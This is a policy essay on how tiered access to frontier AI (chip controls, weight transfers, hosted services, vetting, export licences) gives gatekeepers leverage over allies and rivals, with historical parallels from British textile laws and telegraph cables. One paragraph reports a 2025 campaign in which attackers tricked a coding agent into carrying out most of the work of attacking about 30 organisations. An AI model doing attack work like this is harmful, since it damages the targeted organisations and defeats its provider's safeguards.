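# How tiered access to advanced AI between allies and rivals becomes a source of power

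## What is tiered access to advanced AI?

Tiered access to advanced AI means giving different groups AI of different strength, at different times or on different terms. For example, a company may offer a new model to a few dozen organisations before anyone else, or keep a version with fewer safeguards for security researchers whose identity it has checked. A government may require companies to obtain permission before they serve foreign customers. Both practices became prominent in 2026. In April, the American developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release, and its rival OpenAI then restricted a cybersecurity model. In June, the US government temporarily cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models. After the two companies' decisions, Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that unrestricted access to the best models would soon be the exception.

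### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok in this class, but exclude the narrow AI techniques that security products have used for years. A model can drop out of the class within a year as newer models surpass it.

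An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run, copy or alter the model.

Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Running a trained model, called inference, uses compute every time a user sends a request. Leicht points out that an ordinary software company can serve one more customer at almost no cost, while one more customer for a frontier model occupies chips that developers are already short of. A developer can therefore have a commercial reason to ration access even when it has no security concerns.

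Most people use a frontier model by sending requests over the internet to a data centre, without access to the model's weights. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights and sells only this service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3. Users must then supply the compute, which is expensive for a model of that size, but they don't need anyone's continuing consent to run it. In an intermediate arrangement, a developer physically transfers the weights of a closed model into a customer's secure facility. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a study of Australia's position, mentions classified government systems as the setting for such transfers.

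### Three points of control

A gatekeeper is a state or company that can grant or refuse access to advanced AI. It can control access to the chips, the model weights or the running service, and how much control it keeps after granting access differs greatly among the three.

Governments control chip exports mostly before delivery, by blocking shipments or approving certain buyers in advance. For example, the US Data Center Validated End-User programme authorises exports to preapproved data-centre operators who accept strict compliance measures, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a Georgetown University study. Chips keep working after delivery, but the exporting government can still refuse to supply the next generation, which gives it some leverage because chips become outdated quickly. It has more control if a company under its jurisdiction also runs the data centre. Merchant notes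 that US cloud companies build and operate most of the new data centres in Australia, so Washington could try to direct those companies to limit a service that runs there. Australian law and the companies' contracts would offer some protection, but might not prevent this. Chip controls affect how much AI a country can train or run, but have little effect on which of its citizens use it or what they use it for.

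Transferring a model's weights leaves the gatekeeper with the least control. Nobody can recall a file that others have copied, and the developer cannot monitor how the new holder uses it, add safeguards later or switch it off. But the developer can still withhold the next version. Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset" because a holder without updates falls further behind with each new model. Users of downloaded open weights also fall behind if the developer stops publishing new ones. Some governments still find weights attractive. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the appeal of Chinese open models: a country can build on them in its own jurisdiction, whereas an American president can change the terms on which American firms provide access.

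A provider keeps control of a model it runs as a service. It can monitor customers, change what the model will do for them, slow their service down or end it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with the sale of a fighter aircraft, which stays largely as it was on the day of delivery, while a hosted model can be changed for as long as the customer uses it. Europeans refer to the fear of a sudden withdrawal as the "kill switch", which Fried traces through the French reaction to the June cut-off in *Who Governs the Machine?*

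Even when a strong model is offered only as a service, a customer can collect its answers and train a weaker model on them, a technique called distillation. Closing the customer's account does not recover the answers already collected. Leicht cites reports that distillation accounts for part of the success of developers such as China's DeepSeek, which Leicht places six to nine months behind the frontier. A gatekeeper still has the most to offer, and the most to withdraw, when it provides AI as a service. A country that wants AI nobody can take away has to accept model weights that are weaker or will become outdated.

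### Vetting, licensing, exclusion and trust

Vetting means checking a user's identity, ownership and intended use of the model before granting access. For an individual, this can be much like opening a bank account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI reviews a government identity document, runs "know your customer" checks and looks at signals such as the state of the applicant's device. OpenAI then decides what level of cyber capability the person may use. A member who does not meet the programme's security requirements loses the extra capability but keeps ordinary ChatGPT.

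An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad or to release it to a foreign person. An export can therefore take place inside an office in California, when a foreign employee opens a program. For this reason, the US Commerce Department's letter easing its restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to cover people as well as companies. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* quotes a passage that waives the licence requirement for certain entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A government can also get much of the effect of licensing without a formal licence. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, applies the phrase "de facto" licensing to an American framework for new models. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October 2026.

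Exclusion is the denial of access, and it can happen without an explicit refusal. No rule barred Australia, but Merchant records that Australian organisations were not in the first group to receive Mythos Preview.

Tiered access rests on a ranking of countries, organisations or people by how reliable the gatekeeper judges them to be, which may be called tiered trust. No particular author seems to have defined the term. Among companies, OpenAI comes closest in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, which describes an "identity and trust-based framework". Trust alone does not determine access. A developer may trust a customer completely but have no chips to spare, and a government may withhold a model from a trusted ally in order to get something in return. Chicago Policy Review expects differences in access to shape how much allies trust one another, as well as reflect it.

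American policy often uses the term "trusted partner" for an organisation or government approved for early or exceptional access, but US rules do not publicly define it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, sees reasonable arguments for tiers and does not object to them as such. Its criticism concerns accountability: who sets the tiers, which published criteria they use, and what those given less access can do about it.

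### Five ways of tiering

Tiering by country is the oldest and crudest form of tiering in export control. A US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, sorted countries into groups with different access to AI chips and model weights. Allies have since asked for a ranking that favours them. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported talks among the G7 governments about "trusted partners". The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* says Britain has reportedly lobbied for a list of approved countries.

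A gatekeeper can instead choose organisation by organisation, as Anthropic did when it first gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. It can also admit individuals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of verified people along with hundreds of security teams. A company can know 40 organisations by name, but to admit thousands of people it has to rely on documents and automated checks.

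Tiering by capability varies what customers can do with a model, rather than who can use it. Two customers may use the same underlying model, one with all its safeguards and the other with fewer. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, is a public variant of Mythos 5 with restricted cyberattack abilities. At OpenAI, the difference can be a single setting. Approved users of its Daybreak cybersecurity programme can turn on "reduced refusals" for a request, and otherwise the model applies its standard safeguards. This kind of tiering is hard to see from outside because every customer can truthfully say they have the model.

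The remaining way to tier access is by time. OpenAI did this as early as 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages so that people could study the effects of each. An American trusted-partner programme now gives companies the most advanced models before the public gets them, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. In the full sequence Leicht sketches, US security agencies might get access first, then trusted defenders, then firms that pass strict checks, and everyone else some months later, often through a limited product. In cybersecurity, a delay of a few months can decide whether a defender finds a flaw before an attacker does.

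Gatekeepers usually combine these methods. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 sorted users by both time and country. It was an early release, and Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that it went only to users in the United States.

### Four applicants for one model

Suppose an American developer has a new closed model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and four organisations ask for access: a US power utility, a British bank, an Indian start-up and a Chinese-owned firm. The applicants are invented, and the outcomes are likely, though no particular programme's rules dictate them.

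The utility can get access most easily. Its country is no obstacle, and it has a strong claim as an organisation because a successful attack on it would leave many people without electricity. It may well get the model early and with reduced safeguards, so that its staff can test whether a flaw in the utility's control software would let an attacker in. Individual tiering still applies to those staff. Each engineer may have to prove their identity, and one with a foreign passport may need separate permission.

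As an organisation, the British bank looks much like an American one. Both are large, closely regulated and obvious targets for attack. But while the first release is limited to the United States, the British bank has to wait because of its country, however well it would do in vetting. Meanwhile, American banks can repair flaws that it cannot yet find. If Washington and London then agree on a list of approved countries, the British bank moves up a tier without having changed anything about itself.

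The Indian start-up can use the model, but only the public version, on the public release date and with every safeguard in place. It is too young to have much history for anyone to check, and it protects no system that a government would call critical. These limits may hardly matter to a firm that writes accounting software, but if the firm sells security testing, the safeguards will block some of the tasks its customers pay for. One of the founders might pass an individual check and get more access than the company can.

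The Chinese-owned firm might have its office in Singapore and no employees in China, but vetting covers ownership. Fried describes a growing fear among US policymakers that commercial access to frontier models could pass technology to Chinese companies, wherever they operate. The firm would probably be excluded, and waiting would not change that. It can still download Kimi K3. British and American government testers tried that model on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with their outer safeguards off. This was the gap an excluded firm faced on that task in July 2026.

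### Who supplies the frontier

Tiers matter largely because the four applicants mostly cannot turn to other suppliers for the strongest models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects around the world in its Sovereign AI Index. The index's overview, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, puts 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. The figure is based on data from June 2025, which is old for this field.

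Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). US firms control roughly 70 per cent of AI compute, wherever it is located, and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs.

The same pattern holds for models. Merchant cites a count of 73 cutting-edge models released in 2024 by the United States and China together, and 13 by the rest of the world. As of late 2026, the strongest models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are some months behind and release many of their models with open weights. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are the best-known developers elsewhere, but Merchant judges that both are losing ground and turning towards services for businesses.

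Other governments are spending heavily to change this, and CNAS counts 184 projects. Yet the American chip designer Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects among them, so a country that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on one American supplier often still relies on another for chips. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Most American allies depend on the United States alone, because security concerns keep them from using Chinese systems in their most sensitive work. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". A place in the top tier is worth more as that gap widens.

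## How does control over access become power?

### Trade, dependence and influence

The basic theory comes from *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), in which the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways trade can make a country powerful. The first is the supply effect: imports can strengthen a country directly, for instance by supplying its army with oil. The second is the influence effect: a country gains power over any partner that would suffer if it interrupted their trade. This influence is stronger when the partner gains more from the trade and would find it slower and more painful to replace. If a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour that gets only 2 per cent of its imports from there, both benefit, but only the large country can easily threaten to stop trading.

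Economic size alone is therefore a poor guide to influence. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions by measuring how much pressure countries can exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. That result concerns trade in general, and the United States is much harder to replace as a supplier of frontier AI.

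The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye took up the same problem in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Two countries are interdependent if ending their relationship would harm both, and their interdependence is asymmetrical if it would harm one more than the other. Almost 50 years later, they restated their conclusion in *The End of the Long American Century*, which Kritik Bakış republished. They wrote that asymmetrical interdependence "confers an advantage on the less dependent actor".

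Their book also distinguishes sensitivity, the harm a change does before anyone has adapted to it, from vulnerability, the harm that remains afterwards. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when Anthropic's models disappeared in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their operations stopped mid-task. Those businesses were clearly sensitive, but one that switched to another model within a week and then worked as well as before was not very vulnerable. Threatening it with a second cut-off would give a gatekeeper little power over it.

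### How much can a gatekeeper demand?

The most a country would give up each year to keep its access to frontier AI is roughly V − A + s. Here V is the yearly value of that access after subtracting what the country pays for the service, A is the yearly value of the best alternative, also after costs, and s is the cost of switching, spread over the years. This is because a country that loses access gets A instead of V and also has to pay s.

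Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier access is worth 100 a year to a country (V), its best alternative is worth 70 (A), and switching costs 10 (s). The gatekeeper can extract at most 100 − 70 + 10 = 40 a year, because beyond that the country does better by leaving. If a new open-weight model raises A to 90 and better software tools cut s to 5, the maximum falls to 15. The gatekeeper loses more than half its leverage even though frontier access is worth as much as before.

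The value of A depends on who is making the threat. If one of the three leading American developers withdraws its model, customers can switch to the other two. A might then be 95, and the company could extract at most 15, two-thirds of which comes from the cost of switching. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI companies could cut weaker states off in disputes over taxation or content moderation. A company would have limited leverage in such a dispute unless its competitors joined it or did not serve that country. The US government has jurisdiction over all three developers, so it can leave a country with a much worse alternative.

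A country can also prepare for a cut-off by building a fallback, such as its own data centre running an open-weight model. How much it should pay depends on q, the chance of a cut-off in a given year. If a cut-off would cause a loss of 40, and the fallback would prevent all of it, the fallback is worth up to 40q a year, which is 2 if q is 0.05 and 12 if q is 0.3. A fallback that costs 8 a year is therefore worth buying at the higher risk but not at the lower one. Once the country has the fallback, threatening a cut-off gives the gatekeeper almost no power over it.

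Using the threat therefore makes exit more attractive, and every country that sees a cut-off can raise its estimate of q, even if it wasn't the target. Some governments will pay more than 40q, because a cut-off is most likely during a dispute or a crisis, when access may be worth far more than in an ordinary year. Nye (2019) recalls that *Power and Interdependence* warned of short-term gains turning into long-term losses. One of Nye's examples is President Nixon's restriction of American soybean exports in the 1970s, after which Brazil became a rival exporter.

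### Hubs and the weaponisation of interdependence

Hirschman's theory, like most later work on trade and coercion, concerned pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, looked instead at the networks that carry money and information around the world. These networks tend to form around a few hubs that carry most of the traffic, because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected and a service often becomes more useful as more people join it. Companies build hubs to save money, and governments later discover they can use them against other countries. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain bargaining advantage.

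SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions, is one of Farrell and Newman's two main cases. European and American banks founded it in the 1970s, partly to avoid depending on a system that First National City Bank of New York was developing. By 2016 SWIFT had become a hub itself, serving some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

A government with power over a hub can cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from what passes through the hub. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few watchers could observe everyone else.

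A government can use a network's hub to gather information or cut other countries off only if it has jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that can make the hub's owners obey. The United States and its European allies had both in financial messaging, as long as they agreed with one another. Farrell and Newman found that American agencies could obtain a great deal of information from American internet companies, but that the government had no suitable institutions for making those companies cut other countries off.

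Woodward and Rogoyski apply this theory to frontier AI, where they note that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, rather than a network. This affects how easily customers can leave. A bank gains little by leaving SWIFT on its own, since the banks it needs to reach are still there. A hospital can change its AI model without other hospitals changing theirs. The quality of the model and the work of switching keep the hospital with an American supplier, while cost keeps new suppliers out. By Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, staying at the frontier costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much every year as it did the year before.

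AI is easier to leave than SWIFT for any customer that has a good alternative. Farrell and Newman consider the oil market hard to weaponise because it has many suppliers and no single point of control. If several countries sold models of nearly equal quality, the AI market would resemble the oil market.

The June 2026 order also changed the institutional side by treating a foreigner's remote use of software running in the United States as an export, which earlier American practice generally had not done. This gave the Commerce Department a legal tool for the kind of exclusion that Farrell and Newman had thought out of reach in 2019. But Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it had to disable the models for everybody. A gatekeeper that wants to cut off one group and keep serving the rest must know who its users are. Vetting, which companies introduced to prevent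 misuse, therefore also gives governments a way to withdraw access selectively.

### Four ways to gain from controlling access

Early access gives people and organisations in the top tier a head start, from which they can benefit without anyone threatening those outside, much as in Hirschman's supply effect. An intelligence agency may want early access for attack as well as defence. Leicht points out that an agency holding a stock of undisclosed software flaws would want to learn which of them a new model can find, so that it could use those flaws before anyone repairs them. Woodward and Rogoyski expect firms outside the top tier to lose defensive capability while attacks are increasing, and to lose productivity relative to competitors with uninterrupted access.

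Early access to a stronger model is useful only if the model is much better at a task that matters and insiders can put it to use before outsiders catch up. In cybersecurity the gap can open quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model from 18 months earlier. In most of the economy, organisations take longer to change how they work. A factory that needs three years to reorganise around AI gains little from getting a model three months early. Early access yields lasting power mainly where a temporary advantage has permanent results, such as stolen secrets, a captured market or a new discovery. It might also do so if insiders could use AI to build the next model faster and keep widening their lead.

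**Bargaining over entry.** A gatekeeper can ask a country for a concession before giving it access. This works only if the gatekeeper can refuse access and prevent other suppliers from selling something similar. The concession must also be one that the country can deliver and the gatekeeper can check. Inspectors can see whether a telecoms company has removed its Chinese equipment, but a promise to be a reliable friend is hard to verify.

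A country that has not yet built anything around the model has no switching cost. Its gain from entry is at most V − A, or 30 with the first set of numbers, minus the cost of adopting the technology. After the country has used the model for some years, the gatekeeper could extract 40 by threatening to withdraw access. A gatekeeper may therefore benefit from asking for little at the start and more once the country depends on the model. Governments that know this have reason to ask for guarantees before they sign, while their position is still strong.

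**The threat of withdrawal** works only if the user relies on a service that the gatekeeper can stop, and the gatekeeper keeps the alternatives worse. The user must also believe that the gatekeeper will carry out the threat if refused, and that it will leave the service running if obeyed. Governments often neglect the second belief. If a country expects a fresh demand next year whatever it does now, it gains little by conceding. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June order came without published criteria and at first without exemptions for allies, so foreign governments could not tell what conduct would have protected their access.

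Control over access lets a provider learn how others use its system. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group had tricked its coding agent into attacking roughly 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers were using its commercial service. Ordinary use could also be revealing. Requests to an AI model may contain a company's unfinished designs or a ministry's draft negotiating position, whereas payment messages show who paid whom.

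A government can gain power from foreign customers' AI requests only if the requests pass through a service under its jurisdiction, the provider inspects or keeps them, and the government can obtain them. Farrell and Newman describe the legal authority that American agencies already had to demand records about foreigners from technology companies. Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, said of the internet traffic that passes through American companies: "This is a home game for us." The Anthropic case shows only what a company could see, not that the US government routinely reads foreign customers' requests.

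A gatekeeper that cuts off a user may lose the ability to watch that user. Users who have lost access, or who fear being watched, can run open-weight models on their own machines, where the American provider cannot monitor them. An intelligence agency might therefore prefer to leave a hostile user connected, even if the export-control office would rather remove that user.

### Would the gatekeeper carry out its threat?

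Cutting off a country's access also hurts the gatekeeper, which loses revenue from the customers it excludes and goodwill among others who wonder whether they will be next. Suppose the gatekeeper would lose 15 a year and the excluded country 40. The gatekeeper is less dependent, but if the dispute is over a concession worth only 5, the country may reasonably doubt that the gatekeeper would give up 15 to punish a refusal. The gatekeeper might still do so to frighten others. It might also choose a smaller penalty, such as slower service or later access to the next model, which is a more credible threat because it hurts the gatekeeper less.

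Whoever decides to withhold access bears only part of the loss. In the American case, a company loses the revenue while the government gets the concession. This makes officials more willing to make threats and gives companies a reason to lobby against those threats. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relationship with AI firms, foreign partners may come to mistrust American technology and adopt less of it. The government would therefore be risking the companies' future sales as well as its own goodwill.

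Leicht argues that commercial pressure will protect foreign customers less than it did with earlier software, because serving each customer takes up scarce chips. If a developer with no spare capacity drops a foreign customer, it can give the same chips to the next customer in the queue and lose only the difference between what the two would pay. In the calculation above, the gatekeeper's loss might fall from 15 to almost nothing. The threat to cut off access would then be far more credible, and a country could not rely on its importance as a buyer to protect it.

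There was good evidence of a compute shortage when Leicht wrote in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had so little that it looked for spare capacity in other firms' data centres, including those of its rival xAI. Leicht also argues that although efficiency makes last year's abilities cheaper, the best model at any given time has become more expensive to use. A country that needs the best model because its attackers or competitors have it cannot wait for the price to fall.

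The argument explains less well why foreigners in particular would lose access. A shortage gives a developer a reason to raise prices and sell to whoever pays most, even if that is a German bank rather than a Californian start-up. Leicht allows for this outcome, in which only those who can pay get access. Nationality decides who gets access when governments intervene, for example by giving American buyers a right of first refusal over the output of American models, as supporters of the proposed GAIN Act wanted for American chips.

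Developers can also replace a single firm more easily than a continent of customers. If all foreign customers left at once, American buyers might take up the spare capacity only at a lower price. That would be hard on developers because, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe, their borrowing far exceeds their earnings and they depend on investors' continued confidence. Anthropic reopened its more widely used model to foreign customers on 1 July 2026, 19 days after the order, which suggests that it still wanted their business. Scarce compute weakens small buyers' position, as Leicht says, but a large market keeps some bargaining power. A small country could improve its position by supplying what is scarce, and Leicht proposes that allies offer cheap energy for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access.

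### Allies and rivals

Gatekeepers usually find it easier to threaten rivals, but they tend to get more from threatening allies. Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) documents and explains this pattern in economic sanctions. A rival expects many more conflicts with the country imposing sanctions and fears that conceding would strengthen an opponent and invite further demands, so it resists even when resisting does it serious harm. An ally expects fewer conflicts and can treat the dispute as a single disagreement, so it concedes more readily if the sanctions would hurt enough. The country imposing sanctions also considers future conflict, so it will accept some losses to hurt a rival but hesitates to damage a relationship from which it benefits.

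Washington already keeps its strongest AI models from Chinese firms as far as it can, so it has little access left to withdraw from them. Exclusion may slow a rival down but is unlikely to persuade it to change course. The ability to withdraw access gives the United States leverage mostly over countries that already have it, which are mainly its allies and partners.

Allies also have the best means of retaliating or leaving. Drezner has argued that the dollar-based financial system would most plausibly break down if American allies decided that Washington was abusing its position against their core interests and left. Farrell and Newman agree, because European allies control some of the important hubs or could credibly build new ones. Allies have similar leverage in AI, since Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have key roles in the supply chain for advanced chips. Rivals also control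 hubs. Farrell and Newman argue in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States now has to defend itself against other powers that can use chokepoints against it.

Drezner's evidence came from ordinary economic sanctions, and threats to restrict access to AI may work somewhat differently. An ally that fears for the security of its hospitals and power stations might concede faster than one facing a tariff. But it might also come to expect many more disputes with Washington, and on Drezner's reasoning it would then start to resist as a rival does. Repeated threats could therefore erode the trust that made them effective.

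### Control, diffusion or leverage

A government that controls access still has to decide how to use that control. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Winter-Levy (2024) distinguishes three strategies among American policymakers and their advisers. Supporters of control want to keep the strongest AI within a small club of close allies. Supporters of diffusion want American technology to spread as widely and quickly as possible. Supporters of leverage want to trade access for concessions, country by country. Winter-Levy calls the groupings crude, and a person may favour control for chips and diffusion for software.

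The case for control is strongest if AI is about to improve suddenly and enormously. A lead of a few months could then decide the balance of power, and lost sales would be trivial by comparison. Winter-Levy traces this view to a memo by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who feared that data centres in the Gulf would expose model weights to theft, or that a host government might seize the buildings when a breakthrough was near. Control could also improve safety, because every additional country that can build frontier models adds to the pressure to cut corners on testing, and a small group might find it easier to slow down. Control mostly yields a head start. It provides little bargaining power over excluded countries unless they have some prospect of gaining access, and it gives them a strong reason to finance a competitor.

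Diffusion makes the most sense if AI spreads gradually, like electricity. The countries that use it throughout their economies would then gain the most, and a short period of exclusive access would matter little. Supporters of diffusion also want American firms to reach customers before Chinese ones do, since customers who have built their systems around one supplier find it hard to switch. They fear that if the United States refuses to sell, buyers will turn to other suppliers. Saudi Arabia, which faced restrictions on American chips, expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

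Selling a hosted service widely raises s and deprives competitors of the revenue they need to improve A. The United States would thus gain potential leverage by selling access rather than withholding it. But many supporters of diffusion also favour publishing open weights, which reduces that leverage. Open weights may spread American technology and standards, but they also give every country a better fallback that nobody can withdraw.

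Using access as leverage is most attractive while American technology is scarce and Chinese suppliers cannot yet replace it. Some advocates want only conditions related to AI. For instance, Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe suggested using access to compute to spread safety and security rules, such as protecting model weights against theft. Others would ask for almost anything, from votes at the United Nations to military bases. The narrower demands are easier to defend to allies because they reduce a risk that comes with the technology itself. The broader ones could win more concessions, but they confirm the suspicion that security is a pretext.

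Bargaining also takes time, and competitors can sell in the meantime. Microsoft complained about the long wait for licences for its partnership with the Emirati company G42, and according to Emirati sources, China cited the delays as proof that the United States was arrogant and unreliable. One person in the industry told Winter-Levy that separate quotas for each country would amount to a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusts each government. A low quota could cause offence even in a country that had no use for more chips.

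Above all, the negotiator has to judge the strength of its own position. If American officials think they can extract 40 when the true figure is 15, and they ask for 25, the other country will take its business to a competitor. If they underestimate the figure, they give away a valuable technology for very little. They cannot observe V, A or s directly, and the other government has reason to exaggerate how good its alternatives are. A strong open-weight release can also change A within a week, while an agreement between governments may take a year to negotiate.

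## What did earlier leading powers gain from controlling a technology?

Governments tried to benefit from a technological lead long before AI. In the 18th century, Britain banned the export of its textile machinery and the emigration of the workers who understood it. It did almost the opposite with the telegraph, as British firms carried much of the world's correspondence over cables that the government could monitor and, in wartime, close. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, and from 1999 it regulated commercial satellites as weapons.

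### Britain's machines and skilled workers

*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws that Parliament passed between 1695 and 1799 to keep machines and artisans in the country. They covered clocks, glass, pottery and mining as well as textiles. The first law against luring workers abroad came in 1719, after the financier John Law recruited 200 to 300 people, including wives and apprentices, to work in France. *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon, 2023) describes the penalties during the Napoleonic wars. A recruiter faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. An exporter of machinery lost the goods, paid £200 and could go to prison for a year, while an artisan who emigrated forfeited nationality and property.

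The British government had the most success against recruiters, because officials at a busy port could hardly tell a skilled mechanic from a labourer. Thousands of mechanics sailed to the United States disguised as labourers, according to a history textbook from Macmillan, and by 1812 at least 300 British mechanics worked around Philadelphia. Machines were even harder to stop. In 1822 an informer told the Board of Trade, the department in charge, that smugglers hid machines in packages and sent them to Rye and other places, from which fishermen carried them to the Continent. The Board's efforts had been limited even before 1807 and faded afterwards, and by 1822 it had largely given up.

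Historians differ on how much the laws achieved. J. R. Harris counted about 1,000 artisans and manufacturers who moved from Britain to France between 1710 and 1800, but concluded that the laws "had not been a dead letter". French agents in Britain feared arrest, and the authorities did catch some of their recruits. Jeremy (1977) judged in *Damming the Flood* that the policy became increasingly contradictory and "incapable of enforcement". Harris wrote about the 18th century and Jeremy about the decades after 1780, so both may be right. Bensimon adds that nobody has studied the enforcement of the acts systematically, so it is unclear how many years of advantage they gave Britain.

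Britain's competitors would have needed time even without the laws, because the machines were of little use to people who did not understand them. In 1783 a spinning mule, an advanced machine for making fine yarn, reached Philadelphia from England, but a mechanic there failed to assemble it. Samuel Slater, who had worked for the inventor Richard Arkwright, arrived in 1789 and within about a year had reproduced Arkwright's machinery in Rhode Island. According to Jeremy, Slater decided to leave England after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded another mechanic for a machine.

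French ironmaking followed the same course. In 1817, when British methods were perhaps 35 years ahead of French ones, Georges Dufaud toured the largest ironworks in Britain. The owners showed him every stage of production, but he still needed British workers. He brought over about 50, starting in 1820, when their emigration was illegal, and paid them far more than they would have earned in Wales. He later told a government inquiry that French workers burned more fuel and wasted more iron, and that men who started at 22 or older could not match those trained since childhood. Even so, by the mid-1840s his firm was the fifth-largest iron producer in France. Britain's advantage had lasted a generation or so, probably more because skilled workers were scarce than because of the law. AI developers cannot count on the same protection for model weights, because a copied file runs as well as the original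 on suitable hardware. Whoever steals it needs much less help than the mechanic in Philadelphia did.

Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824. Reformers had argued that a gentleman could spend his fortune in France while a poor man could not take his only asset, his skill, to the best market. They also pointed out that fear of prosecution kept artisans who had already left from coming home. Textile manufacturers insisted on keeping the ban on machinery, and the government settled on licensing exports. Between 1825 and 1843 the Board of Trade received 2,098 applications and refused about 10 per cent. In an early case of tiering by country, it usually approved exports to New Zealand, Egypt and India, which it did not regard as competitors, and tightly controlled those to Europe and the United States.

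Britain banned machinery exports to protect the manufacturers who used the machines. Machine-makers lost sales and objected. In an 1826 debate recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, a member of Parliament predicted that without the ban "England might supply the whole world with machinery". He also complained that skilled artisans were emigrating to build abroad the machines Britain refused to sell. Parliament lifted the ban in 1843, when continental and American workshops were already making a growing number of their own machines. Some British industries still kept their lead. Nottingham, for example, dominated both lace and lace machinery until the middle of the 20th century, even though smugglers had been taking lace machines across the Channel since the Napoleonic wars.

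### Britain's telegraph cables

In the early 1890s British firms owned about two-thirds of the world's submarine telegraph cables. Britain had the most advanced industry, plenty of capital, and a merchant fleet and colonies that needed the service, so its firms reached this position without any ban on foreigners. Foreign merchants, newspapers and governments used British cables because they were often the best or only route.

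Britain's cable network was also hard to attack. According to Oxford's Museum of the History of Science, an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa. Britain and its companies controlled most of the equipment for cutting and repairing cables, and the Royal Navy could protect the ships that did the work.

When Britain censored telegrams to southern Africa during the Boer War, other governments noticed how much they depended on British cables. France and Germany then laid more of their own, as would be expected of countries that thought a cut-off had become more likely. But Britain could still cut Germany's cables. The Maritime Foundation's *The security of subsea cables* reports that in 1912 a British defence committee approved a plan to cut all of Germany's main international cables if war came. In August 1914 the cable ship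 *Alert* cut the lines that ran from Emden through the Channel to France, Spain, Africa and the Americas. Other crews cut more distant cables, including one between Liberia and Brazil.

Britain's cable-cutting in World War One isolated Germany and also pushed messages onto lines that Britain could read. According to the historian Dunley, selective cutting and the government's close ties with the cable companies together forced the world's communications onto Allied-controlled infrastructure. The BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* reports that 180 censors at offices in the United Kingdom handled 50,000 messages a day, and another 400 worked at 120 stations overseas. Over the whole war, 80 million messages were subject to censorship.

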